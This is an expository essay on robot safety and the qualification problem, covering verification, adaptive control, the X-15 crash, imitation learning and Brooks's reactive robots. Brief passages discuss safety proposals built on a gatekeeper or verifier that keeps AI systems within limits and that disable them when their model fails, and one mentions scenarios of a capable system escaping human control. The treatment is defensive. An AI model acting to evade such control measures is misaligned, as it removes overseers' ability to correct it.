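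Ladkin also argues that nobody could judge a model if people had access only to models. To compare a model aeroplane with a real one, somebody has to look at the real one. But then it must sometimes be possible to describe the real thing directly in the specification. Ladkin therefore concludes that people can prove some systems correct, such as a program that computes a mathematical function. To allow for hardware failure and operator error, an engineer can prove conditional statements: that the system works *or* the hardware has failed, or that it works *if* the operator follows the manual.

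This refutes the universal version of Smith's claim, but the claim still roughly holds for robots. Ladkin concedes that for the drug pump and the missile alarm it may be impossible to establish that the requirements match what users intend. An operator that predicts the result of grasping a book resembles those cases more than it resembles arithmetic. The description on(book, table) can be true, as in Ladkin's jacket example, and still not settle whether the grasp will succeed. To support a prediction, a description must also include everything that affects the outcome.

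Conditional statements are useful, but they leave the risk that the condition is false. An engineer may be able to prove that a robot stops within two metres if the floor is dry, but somebody or something still has to check the floor. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, has argued in a column quoted on egdaylight's blog that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, most of the danger comes from what a proof assumes.

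A recent robot shows how this works in practice. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, built a small wheeled machine that scans its surroundings with a laser about five times a second. When an obstacle enters a strip in front of the robot, it begins to turn. Chandler and colleagues prove that no obstacle can enter the robot's safe zone while it drives straight, provided the strip is deep enough. The required depth is

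$$v\,\Delta t + \epsilon,$$

the distance that the robot should cover between two scans plus the error in that prediction. They state that $\epsilon$ is impossible to predict and recommend a fixed tolerance in its place. The guarantee then holds as long as the real error never exceeds the tolerance.

The proof also requires that nothing else moves and that the robot doesn't drift sideways. In tests where nothing else moved, the robot had no collisions, while a simpler controller had nine. But a child walking towards the robot at one metre per second would get 20 cm closer between scans, which the theorem doesn't account for. The proof is sound, and readers can see from its listed conditions where it stops applying.

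Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that a theorem about the real world is a theorem about a mathematical model, which people can use to make predictions and then check them. Newton's laws cannot explain an electron or a black hole, but they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. However, physicists know fairly well where Newton's laws break down, while the engineers of a household robot seldom know this about their own model.

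### Verifying AI systems against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier can check its outputs.

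The guarantee then depends on the world model, which by the definition of a guaranteed safe system must cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. Meeting that requirement would come close to solving the qualification problem. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to people. Its world model is described as the layouts of homes, the variety of household tasks and the constraints on the robot's behaviour. The paper does not explain how anyone would tell whether this list was complete.

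Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be "sound abstractions" of the laws of physics rank higher still. A sound abstraction satisfies a relaxed version of Munson's condition. It must allow every outcome that can happen, but it need not predict exactly which one will.

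The relaxation helps a great deal. A model in which a commanded roll of one metre can move the robot anywhere from zero to one metre allows for the wet floor, even if its author never thought of wet floors. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people the same way, as capable of any behaviour within a specified set. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set, so nobody needs to predict what a particular person will do.

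Setting wide limits on what might happen makes the robot cautious. If it can slide up to one metre on each roll, then after ten rolls it could be anywhere along ten metres, so it needs a landmark almost at once. If a person may move at two metres per second in any direction and the robot needs half a second to stop, it has to stay more than a metre away, which makes it hard to hand anyone a book. Engineers could instead make the robot so slow and weak that touching a person does no harm. Even wide limits can leave out some conditions, such as a ramp on which the robot slides further than one metre.

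Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and their simplest answer is to include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second for eight hours, or 288,000 steps, and that $\epsilon$ is one in a million. The guarantee for the whole day is then about 75%. The true figure could be much better, because not every modelling error causes harm. Guaranteeing 99.9% would require an $\epsilon$ of about 3.5 in a billion. Showing by testing that $\epsilon$ is this low would take some 24,000 hours of operation without a modelling error, in conditions like those the robot will meet. This follows from the same statistical rule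 that limited what could be concluded from Shakey's record. The formula is valid, but $\epsilon$ is hard to find because it measures the conditions that nobody has modelled.

They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated and dangerous plans. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the scenarios that worry them most, in which a very capable system escapes human control. It is not very persuasive for ordinary robots, because a machine can crush a hand without predicting anything accurately.

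Dalrymple and colleagues' most general answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a property, then presumably nobody can guarantee it in any other way. Testing depends on assumptions too, because a million safe miles are weak evidence of safety if other drivers later start behaving more aggressively around autonomous cars. This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on testing alone. But people can make explicit only the assumptions they are aware of, whereas a trial on a real street can expose a robot to conditions its designers never considered. That is a reason to use both models and tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues do recommend a portfolio of methods.

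For conditions that are still missed, they propose monitoring the system in use and disabling it when its world model appears to be wrong. Because a moving car can't safely be left without a controller, a trustworthy backup would take over, with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This is execution monitoring with a better fallback than Shakey's six-inch retreat. It depends on sensors that can detect the discrepancy and on a backup whose own assumptions still hold when the main system's have failed.

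Some researchers hope that a learned model could cover what engineers forget. The forum post *The Moonrise Problem* accepts Smith's argument about hand-written specifications and imagines a system that learns to predict radar readings, satellite images and news reports. A proof would then show that a variable inside that system corresponds to what people mean by a nuclear exchange. The post assumes, without proof, that the system predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, because a system without that ability is probably not very dangerous yet. For a robot in a kitchen, this would assume an answer to the main question, which is whether learned systems cope with unfamiliar conditions.

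### The state of the work in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research. ARIA initially wanted to build a "gatekeeper", a specialized AI that would fully understand the real-world consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. It aimed to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain.

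The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected, which made it less useful to pay a team to develop specialized ones. The leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 thesis, that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

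Software is a sensible place to start, because much of a program's environment is other programs, which people can describe exactly. Ammann cites an earlier American military project in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

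AI is making proofs much easier to produce, so Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. The programme therefore also funds tools that search for hidden assumptions and check during operation whether observations fit the model. It lists robots in human environments as a possible later application.

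## What control theory shows about controllers that adapt or learn

A planner chooses a robot's next action, and low-level controllers move its joints and wheels. These controllers depend on another kind of written model, a set of equations for how the machine responds to commands. Engineers rarely know every number in those equations, so since the 1950s they have built controllers that adjust some of the numbers while the machine runs. Other controllers learn the whole mapping from sensor readings to actions. Control theory has fairly precise results on how far either method spares engineers from having to foresee every condition.

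### Feedback and adaptation

A feedback controller measures what the machine is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and uses the difference to correct the command. If an arm sags under a heavy book, the controller commands more upward force, even though its model doesn't include the book's weight. Feedback therefore compensates for many modelling errors that nobody has identified. But the machine has to respond promptly, because a correction that takes effect too late can push it the wrong way.

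Suppose a motor's speed $y$ responds to a command $u$ according to

$$\dot y = -y + 2u,$$

where $\dot y$ is the rate at which the speed changes. An operator requests a speed $r$, and the controller computes $u = k_y y + k_r r$. The two gains, $k_y$ and $k_r$, set how strongly it reacts to the measured speed and to the request. The engineers want the motor to behave like a faster "reference model", $\dot y_m = -3y_m + 3r$. Substituting $u$ into the motor's equation shows that $k_y = -1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ achieve this exactly.

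That calculation requires the constants −1 and 2. In adaptive control, the controller adjusts some numbers during use while the form of its equations stays fixed, so it can find the right gains without being given the constants. A common rule uses the error $e = y_m - y$:

$$\dot k_y = y\,e, \qquad \dot k_r = r\,e.$$

If the motor runs too slowly while the request is positive, $r\,e$ is positive and $k_r$ rises. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that such rules drive the error to zero for a wide range of unknown constants. The proofs assume that the equation has the right form.

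### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated such a controller on a machine that broke this assumption slightly. Their controller assumed the first-order equation above. In the simulated machine, the command first passed through an extra stage, such as an amplifier might add:

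$$\dot y = -y + 2v, \qquad \ddot v + 30\dot v + 229v = 229u.$$

After a change in $u$, the extra stage's output $v$ settles at the new value in about 0.4 seconds with almost no overshoot, so the two machines respond almost identically to slow commands. But the delays add up when the command changes quickly. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the response lags by half a cycle, so the motor slows down when the command goes up.

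Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at $k_y = -0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$, which would be stable if nothing adjusted them, and requested

$$r = 0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t.$$

With these gains, the oscillating part of the output is inverted relative to the request and about 7% of its size. The error is therefore positive, on average, when the request is high, so the rule raises $k_r$. This would reduce the error in the assumed machine, but in the real one it enlarges the inverted response and hence the error, so the rule raises $k_r$ further. In the simulation, the gains and the oscillation grew steadily until the output became violently unstable. At that point the gains were still well inside the range that would have been safe if the controller had stopped adjusting them.

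A slightly larger request at about half the frequency caused no trouble, but disturbances did. The table lists the runs.

| Request | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | stable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | slow drift of the gains, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | slow drift of the gains, then unstable |

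The drift has a simple cause. If the measured speed contains a disturbance $n$, the error contains $-n$, and their product contains $-n^2$. A square is never negative, so $k_y$ keeps moving in the same direction. In the assumed machine that would not matter, because any negative $k_y$ is stable. In the complete machine, the standard stability test for fixed gains requires

$$31 \times 259 > 229 - 458k_y,$$

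which fails once $k_y$ falls below about −17.

Unmodelled dynamics cause this failure, which is hard to notice because the output seems to settle while the gain drifts towards a limit that does not appear in the controller's equations. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. The run with the slower oscillation failed after roughly nine minutes. With a tenth of the disturbance it would have lasted about 15 hours, so the problem would not have shown up in an afternoon of testing.

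In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that a physical system using these algorithms would eventually become unstable. The 1985 version limits the warning to the algorithms as published and says that further work must establish how the adaptive systems already in use differ from them. It recommends the algorithms only where engineers can guarantee stability in some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

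### Åström's explanation and later repairs

Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control theorist, gave a different explanation in a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. A constant request provides only enough information to determine one number, but the controller was adjusting two. In the motor example, every pair of gains with $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$ gives the correct steady speed. These pairs form a line that includes both (−1, 1.5), which is safe, and (−20, 20.5), which is unstable in the complete machine. The data fit both pairs equally well, so small disturbances can push the gains along the line.

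Åström says the difficulties disappear if the request varies enough to determine both gains, at frequencies low enough for the simple equation to hold, and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues accept that such variation helps but warn that it may allow for only extremely small modelling errors. Åström's account seems more useful to an engineer because it predicts when the drift will occur, but it is hard to apply on a robot because the task determines the requests. A robot holding a tray still for ten minutes produces almost no information about its dynamics. For such cases, Åström suggests adding small test movements or switching the adaptation off, on the principle "don't fit a model to bad data".

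Later repairs mostly limit how far the gains can move or add a term that pulls them back. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, writes that such methods largely relieve these problems but do not eliminate them if engineers don't fully know the nature of the uncertainty. They also give up the promise of zero error. Nguyen's own rule for $k_y$, with an adaptation rate $\gamma$, is

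$$\dot k_y = \gamma\,(y\,e - \nu y^2 k_y),$$

in which the second term pulls the gain towards zero. Nguyen calculates that the Rohrs machine needs $\nu$ to be at least 0.117 and chooses 0.426 for a comfortable margin. With fast adaptation, the controller then behaves as if its feedback gain were about −4.7, well clear of −17, and the motor settles about 10% below the requested speed. That is a reasonable price for stability. But the calculation uses the complete equation, including the stage that the original controller's designers left out. An engineer who didn't know about that stage could not have calculated $\nu$ this way.

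In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) ran the test in flight, adding an adaptive controller to the commercial autopilot of a small uncrewed aircraft. They used software to distort the aircraft's response in ways the controller's equations omitted. One distortion imitated a flexing airframe, and another test locked the left aileron in place. They first used a controller like the one Rohrs and colleagues had studied, to check that the set-up reproduced the old instability. The newer L1 design estimates errors quickly but filters its commands so that they don't excite fast, poorly known motions. It remained stable and predictable in the flight tests. This is good evidence that adaptive control has improved since 1985, although the team chose the distortions, and the filter has to be set for an assumed range of fast motions.

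### The X-15 crash

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened before any of this theory existed. The aircraft was an X-15, an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. The third of the three X-15s had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, because the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously between thick air and the edge of space.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that adjusted its own gain in flight. The system compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by the gain. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept this oscillation below a set size. Engineers therefore did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and the aircraft responded in nearly the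 same way at almost all speeds and altitudes where the surfaces had any effect. But the gain sometimes rose past the critical value for stability, and the aircraft's motions then grew because of slack in the mechanism and limits in the electronics.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

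1. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment on the wingtip disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The disturbance lasted almost three minutes. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on.
2. The aircraft began a slow drift in heading. Adams switched an important display to a mode that pilots seldom used, and later seems to have read it as if it were in its normal mode.
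3. Ground controllers repeatedly told him that the flight looked good. Four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.
4. About half a minute later, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive.
5. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, 26 degrees per second.
6. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

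Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of this sequence to the arcing, not to the adaptive controller. The arcing came from equipment that nobody had been required to test for flight conditions. They think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it. They conclude that the loads from the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams should have disengaged it when he took manual control of the small steering rockets, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, similarly stress how the electrical, control and instrument failures combined to affect both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions.

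Nguyen is right that adaptive instability contributed to the crash, but that statement leaves out most of the causes. The controller contributed heavily to the break-up and much less to the spin. It is unknown whether Adams would have pulled out of the dive without the oscillations.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are more optimistic about what a better controller could have done. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off heading and went into a spinning dive. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the flight. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a design. That conclusion goes too far, because the modern controller's equations include an unknown loss of effectiveness, the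 same fault that the simulation introduced, but have no term for a pilot misreading a display.

The flight record alone can't show whether the MH-96 made the X-15 more dangerous. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), the Flight 3-65 accident was, as of 2014, the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The third X-15, which carried the MH-96, made 65 of the programme's 199 flights. If every flight had been equally risky, there was about a one-in-three chance that the programme's one fatal accident would involve that aircraft.

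### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Controllers trained to imitate a person don't assume an equation for the machine, but their small errors can lead them into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can worsen a controller's performance.

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and that the learner, in situations typical of the expert, picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Count one unit of cost for every bad step. If mistakes had no consequences for later steps, the expected cost would be $\epsilon T$. Now suppose that the first mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations never went, and that in the worst case every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$, and its probability is at most $\epsilon$, so the expected cost is at most

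$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

This grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's bound is $\epsilon T^2$, about twice as large, because it allows for mistakes concentrated in the early steps, where they do the most damage.

Suppose the robot on the book errand makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, or 300 steps, with an error rate of one in a thousand. If mistakes did not affect later steps, it would average 0.3 bad steps per errand. If it never recovers from a mistake, so that every later step is also bad, it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake and averages about 41 bad steps across all errands. On an errand twice as long, the average is about 149, or 3.6 times as many. Lowering the training error helps, but the error rate has to fall to about a quarter to keep the average number of bad steps the same on the longer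 errand.

The result is a worst case. Small errors do little harm in many tasks, such as closing a drawer whose rails guide a hand that pushes slightly off centre. The bound also stops being informative once $\epsilon T$ exceeds one, since a robot can't take more bad steps than there are steps. The result explains why a high score on recorded data can be poor evidence of safety, but it doesn't predict how often a particular robot will fail.

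### Data from the learner's own mistakes

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, while the expert records the right action for each situation it reaches. Engineers add these corrections to the data, retrain the learner and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the data include situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to and the actions needed to recover from them.

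If one mistake can now cost at most $u$ bad steps, including the mistake itself, the expected cost is roughly

$$u\,\epsilon\,T,$$

with $\epsilon$ measured in the situations the learner actually visits. For the book errand with $u = 5$, that is 1.5 bad steps, or 3 on an errand twice as long. In a test with a racing game, a learner trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, since they were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of correction, a learner trained with DAgger no longer fell off the track.

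The improvement depends on the robot being able to recover from its mistakes. If it drops a vase, no later action brings the cost back down, and $u$ is as large as the number of steps left in the task. DAgger also requires an expert who can say what the right action would have been, which is awkward for a person watching a steering wheel they don't control. The learner has to make mistakes during training, which is harmless in a racing game, but on a real road someone has to be ready to take over.

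Even when all this works, DAgger deals only with the distribution shift that the learner's own actions cause. It collects data only under the conditions present during training, so if the floor was always dry, the learner has no data from wet floors even after 15 rounds.

### Training on varied simulations

Simulation offers a way to meet wet floors before a real robot does. Engineers let a controller practise in thousands of simulated worlds and change the physics from one to the next, drawing friction, weights, delays and lighting at random from chosen ranges. Training looks for the controller $\pi$ with the lowest average cost,

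$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[J(\pi, c)],$$

where $c$ is one set of conditions, $p$ the distribution from which the engineers draw it, and $J$ the cost of using the controller in those conditions. The real world then need not match any one simulation, provided it behaves like something within the range.

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in this way to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The hand could still do most of the movements, though less well, while wearing a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together, neither of which had been simulated. Its neural network had a memory, so it could adjust to the physics during an attempt, much as an adaptive controller adjusts its gains. The glove was probably still within the range of training conditions in a broader sense, because it mainly changed friction and the movement of the joints, and the simulations had varied both. Training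 can therefore cover conditions that nobody simulated, provided they affect the robot through properties that the simulations varied.

Varying the simulated conditions does not prepare a robot for a condition that acts through something the simulator holds fixed. If simulated floors are always rigid, for example, varying their friction does not prepare the robot for a floorboard that gives way. An average success rate can also hide a dangerous case within the simulated range. If one simulated floor in a hundred is icy, a controller that falls on every icy floor and on no other still succeeds 99% of the time. If a controller passes 3,000 random simulations without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand in worlds drawn the same way, but the result does not limit its failure rate in other worlds. Engineers can widen the simulated ranges, but the controller may then become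 slow and cautious everywhere, like a verified robot whose model allows for very slippery floors.

Adjustment and training therefore help most when the new condition belongs to the family that the equation's form or the training data already covers. Two gains can be adjusted to fit any motor that obeys the first-order equation, whatever its constants, but adjusting them cannot add the missing stage to the controller's model. A network trained across many frictions may work with a new one without anyone measuring it, which is an advantage over a fixed written value. Somebody still has to decide what to vary in training, and so faces the qualification problem again. One advantage of the written controller is that an engineer who learns about the missing stage can calculate that $k_y$ must stay above −17. Engineers can seldom calculate such a limit for a large neural network, so they have to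 look for it by changing the conditions and measuring how far performance drops.

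## The critics of predefined models and the robots they built

An engineer who uses adaptive controllers or varied simulations still has to decide in advance what may vary. Several critics of early AI objected to a more basic assumption, that a robot should act on a description of the world at all. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that nobody can write down the knowledge behind skilled action. Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, argued that plans don't determine what people do. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that had no central model. These critics were mostly arguing about the nature of intelligence, and even their good arguments may not support conclusions about safety.

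### Skill that nobody can write down

Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, the year the Shakey project ended. Its central argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A fact helps an agent only if the agent can tell that it is relevant to the present situation.
2. If engineers write rules for deciding what is relevant, the agent needs further rules for applying those, and so on without end.
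3. People avoid this regress because they have a background of bodily skills and habits, which makes some things stand out as mattering.
4. This background is know-how. It is not a large store of facts that somebody could type in.
5. A machine that has only facts and rules will therefore lack ordinary human competence, however long the list.

Dreyfus's favourite illustration was driving. An instructor tells a beginner to change gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, allowing for the hill and the load, and usually can't state a rule that covers all this.

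The second step describes much the same difficulty as the qualification problem, which McCarthy recognized even though he was on the other side of the debate. The fourth is harder to accept as a claim about machines. Even if drivers can't state their rule, an automatic gearbox changes gear well enough by rules that engineers wrote. A robot can also be safe without human skill, as when it works in a cage or is too weak to hurt anyone. Dreyfus's prediction of where a model will have gaps is the part of his argument that is useful for safety. People find the background too obvious to mention, so an engineer who checks the model line by line is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

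### Plans as one resource among several

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, reject the idea that a plan is like a computer program, which a simple "executive" carries out step by step, for four reasons. Constructing such plans is computationally intractable in realistic cases. Other agents and outside events change the world unpredictably. The plan has to include an impractical amount of detail, because the executive can't fill any in. And the symbols in the plan must be matched to real objects, which is easy if every object has a bar code but hard for suitcases at an airport. They conclude that an agent should use a plan as one resource among others while it continually reconsiders what to do.

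Their example is a one-sentence set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station three blocks away. Three people who didn't know the area all found the station with it, even though it omitted a fence they had to walk around and named a street that had no sign near the junction. It also relied on them having the sense to disobey "down to the end of the street" if slush or dangerous-looking people were in the way.

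Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two navigators described by earlier anthropologists. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, starts with only an objective and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. Suchman argues that all action, even planned action, is of the second kind. She studied people using a large photocopier with a computerized help system whose designers had assumed that users follow plans, and found that the system's insensitivity to particular circumstances was a fundamental limitation. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most details because the traveller can also look at the terrain.

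This is sound as a warning against carrying out plans blindly, and Shakey's first version supports it. PLANEX was already more than a pure executive, since it chose each action by what currently held in its model. But it still belongs to the systems that Agre and Chapman compare to a driver who waits for the car to hit something before changing direction. They also point out that checking preconditions won't catch every mistake, since putting trousers on over shoes violates no precondition but is rarely sensible.

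Suchman's comparison of a plan to a map also suggests a reason to keep some plans. A chart can mark a reef that nobody on deck can see, while looking at the terrain protects a traveller only from dangers that are visible in time. The Boston directions were short because the walkers supplied the missing sense. A robot without this sense may walk into the slush, so giving plans a smaller role moves the difficulty from the program that writes the plan to the program that uses it.

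Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that used no plans, to play a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Pengi identified bees by descriptions relative to itself, such as "the bee I am chasing", which can apply to different bees at different times. A planner would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and keep track of it. Pengi played decently and often abandoned one course of action when a better one appeared. But it also regularly did "silly things in situations for which we haven't yet wired it", and Agre and Chapman accept that many other activities require plans.

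Those silly mistakes look much like the failures of a written model with gaps. Chapman reports a related objection by the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, who argued that systems that store a response for every situation in advance grow exponentially in size with the number of possible states of the domain. Thirty conditions that can each be true or false give more than a billion combinations. Pengi's descriptions shorten the list considerably, since one rule covers every bee, but someone still has to anticipate bees when writing the rules.

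### The world as its own best model

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argues that Shakey, the Stanford Cart and a French robot called Hilare were slow largely because their software spent so much time on perception and on building a model of the world. Their planners then worked from the model alone. Nobody extended these robots to surroundings full of moving people. Brooks also argues that a robot can't obtain a complete internal model of its surroundings and doesn't need one, because its sensors can supply the information each activity requires when it is needed. He concludes, under the slogan "The world is its own best model," that robots should keep consulting their sensors instead of a central model.

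Brooks's alternative is the subsumption architecture. Engineers divide the robot's control into layers, each connecting sensors to motors and producing a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. They build and debug the lowest layer first, then add others. All the layers run at once, and a higher layer can replace the signals of a lower one. The first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. Brooks described its three layers in his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*.

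The lowest layer treats each echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance. A separate reflex halts forward motion if something is directly ahead. The second layer picks a random heading every ten seconds or so and adds it to the repulsion. The third looks for distant open places and substitutes a heading towards one of them. With the first two layers running, the robot moves in the direction

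$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w} - \sum_i \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^2},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the heading from the wandering layer, $\mathbf{u}_i$ points towards echo $i$, and $d_i$ is its distance. Suppose, for illustration, that the wandering heading and an echo from one metre away both have strength 1, and that the walls are too far away to matter.

1. The wandering layer picks north, and the robot rolls north.
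2. A person appears two metres away to the north-east. The repulsion has strength 0.25 and points south-west, so the robot's course bends 12 degrees to the left.
3. The person keeps coming. At one metre, the course has turned by about 67 degrees. At half a metre, the repulsion has strength 4 and outweighs the wandering heading, so the robot backs away roughly to the south-west.
4. If the person steps directly in front of the moving robot, the reflex stops it.
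5. The person walks off, the echoes fade and the wandering heading is all that remains. The robot resumes wandering.

Allen never records that a person was there, so it has nothing to delete afterwards. Shakey would have had to add an object to its model, make a new plan, and later detect that the object had gone. If Allen's wandering layer stopped working, the layer beneath would still move the robot out of the way. This design is much better than Shakey's for avoiding collisions with moving people.

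### What the robots did in ordinary offices

Brooks made it a rule that his group would not alter the surroundings to suit its robots. The robots were supposed to work equally well when cleaners walked past, someone moved the furniture, the lighting changed, or the sensors drifted. He reports that almost all of them ran in areas where people unconnected with the research wandered freely. He also wanted engineers to test a robot from the first day in the most complex environment they intended it for. This is a good way to find conditions that nobody listed, whichever kind of controller the robot has.

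Allen kept away from moving people and did not hit static obstacles. A later robot, Herbert, had the job of finding a soda can somewhere in the offices, grasping it and returning with it to its starting point. Brooks reports tens of trials of finding cans, over 100 successful pick-ups and many hours of navigation, but only one run in which Herbert combined all of these. Its chips worked loose from their sockets after 15 minutes on average, which limited how long it could run. Another robot, Toto, built a map of landmarks in an office and used it to travel between them. The six-legged Genghis, 35 centimetres long, walked over rough ground.

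These demonstrations show that a robot can do something useful without a central model, but they give little evidence of how often the robots failed. Brooks gives no count of unsuccessful grasps, and even 100 successful grasps in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of 3%. A single complete run shows that Herbert could do the whole job, but it may still have failed most of the time. Failures probably did little harm, since the robots were small and slow.

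Brooks acknowledges these limits in *New Approaches to Robotics*, writing that performance is hard to evaluate, that the field rarely runs explicit controlled experiments, and that the community needs to make more comparisons. He also concedes that, twenty years after Shakey, no mobile robot had matched every aspect of its performance in an ordinary office. Shakey's prepared rooms made its job easier, but that job included working out how to block a door with a box, which Allen could not have done. Shakey, in turn, could not have dodged people. The two robots therefore don't test the competing designs on the same task.

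In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He recommends "softbots", programs that act in real software environments. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describe one whose "sensors" were internet search services and whose "effectors" were commands for sending mail and handling files. Researchers can cheaply run systematic experiments on softbots, which Brooks's evidence lacks. Etzioni also sees an advantage in avoiding the "thorny but peripheral" problems of perception and movement, but these problems are central to physical safety, because injuries often happen when a robot fails to detect a person or its wheel slips. Researchers can use softbots to test how a planner copes with missing information, but not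 whether a robot arm is safe near a person.

### Hazards that constant sensing misses

Constant sensing helps most with the problem of outdated information. Brooks's group limited Herbert's memory to three seconds so that it wouldn't act on old readings. Even three-second-old information can be outdated near people, since someone walking briskly covers about four metres in that time, but Herbert's behaviours mostly used the latest readings.

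The protection depends on the sensors. Brooks explains that a surface at an unfavourable angle can act as a mirror for sonar, so that the sensor picks up a secondary reflection from something else. Suppose a glass door is half a metre away and the sonar measures three metres. The repulsion in the calculation above is then 36 times too weak, and the robot keeps moving towards the glass. The reflex that should halt it uses the same sonar and may fail at the same moment, so Allen can fail silently even though it has no model that could be out of date.

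A missing echo is worse, because it produces no repulsion and the robot treats the space as free. This is another form of the closed-world assumption. The top of a staircase, for example, returns no echo to a sensor that points horizontally. Allen's third layer, which looks for distant open places, might even have steered the robot towards the stairs. An engineer can add a sensor that points at the floor, but must first think of stairs. Shakey's planner would have needed stairs in its model, so in this case both designs depend on the engineer anticipating them.

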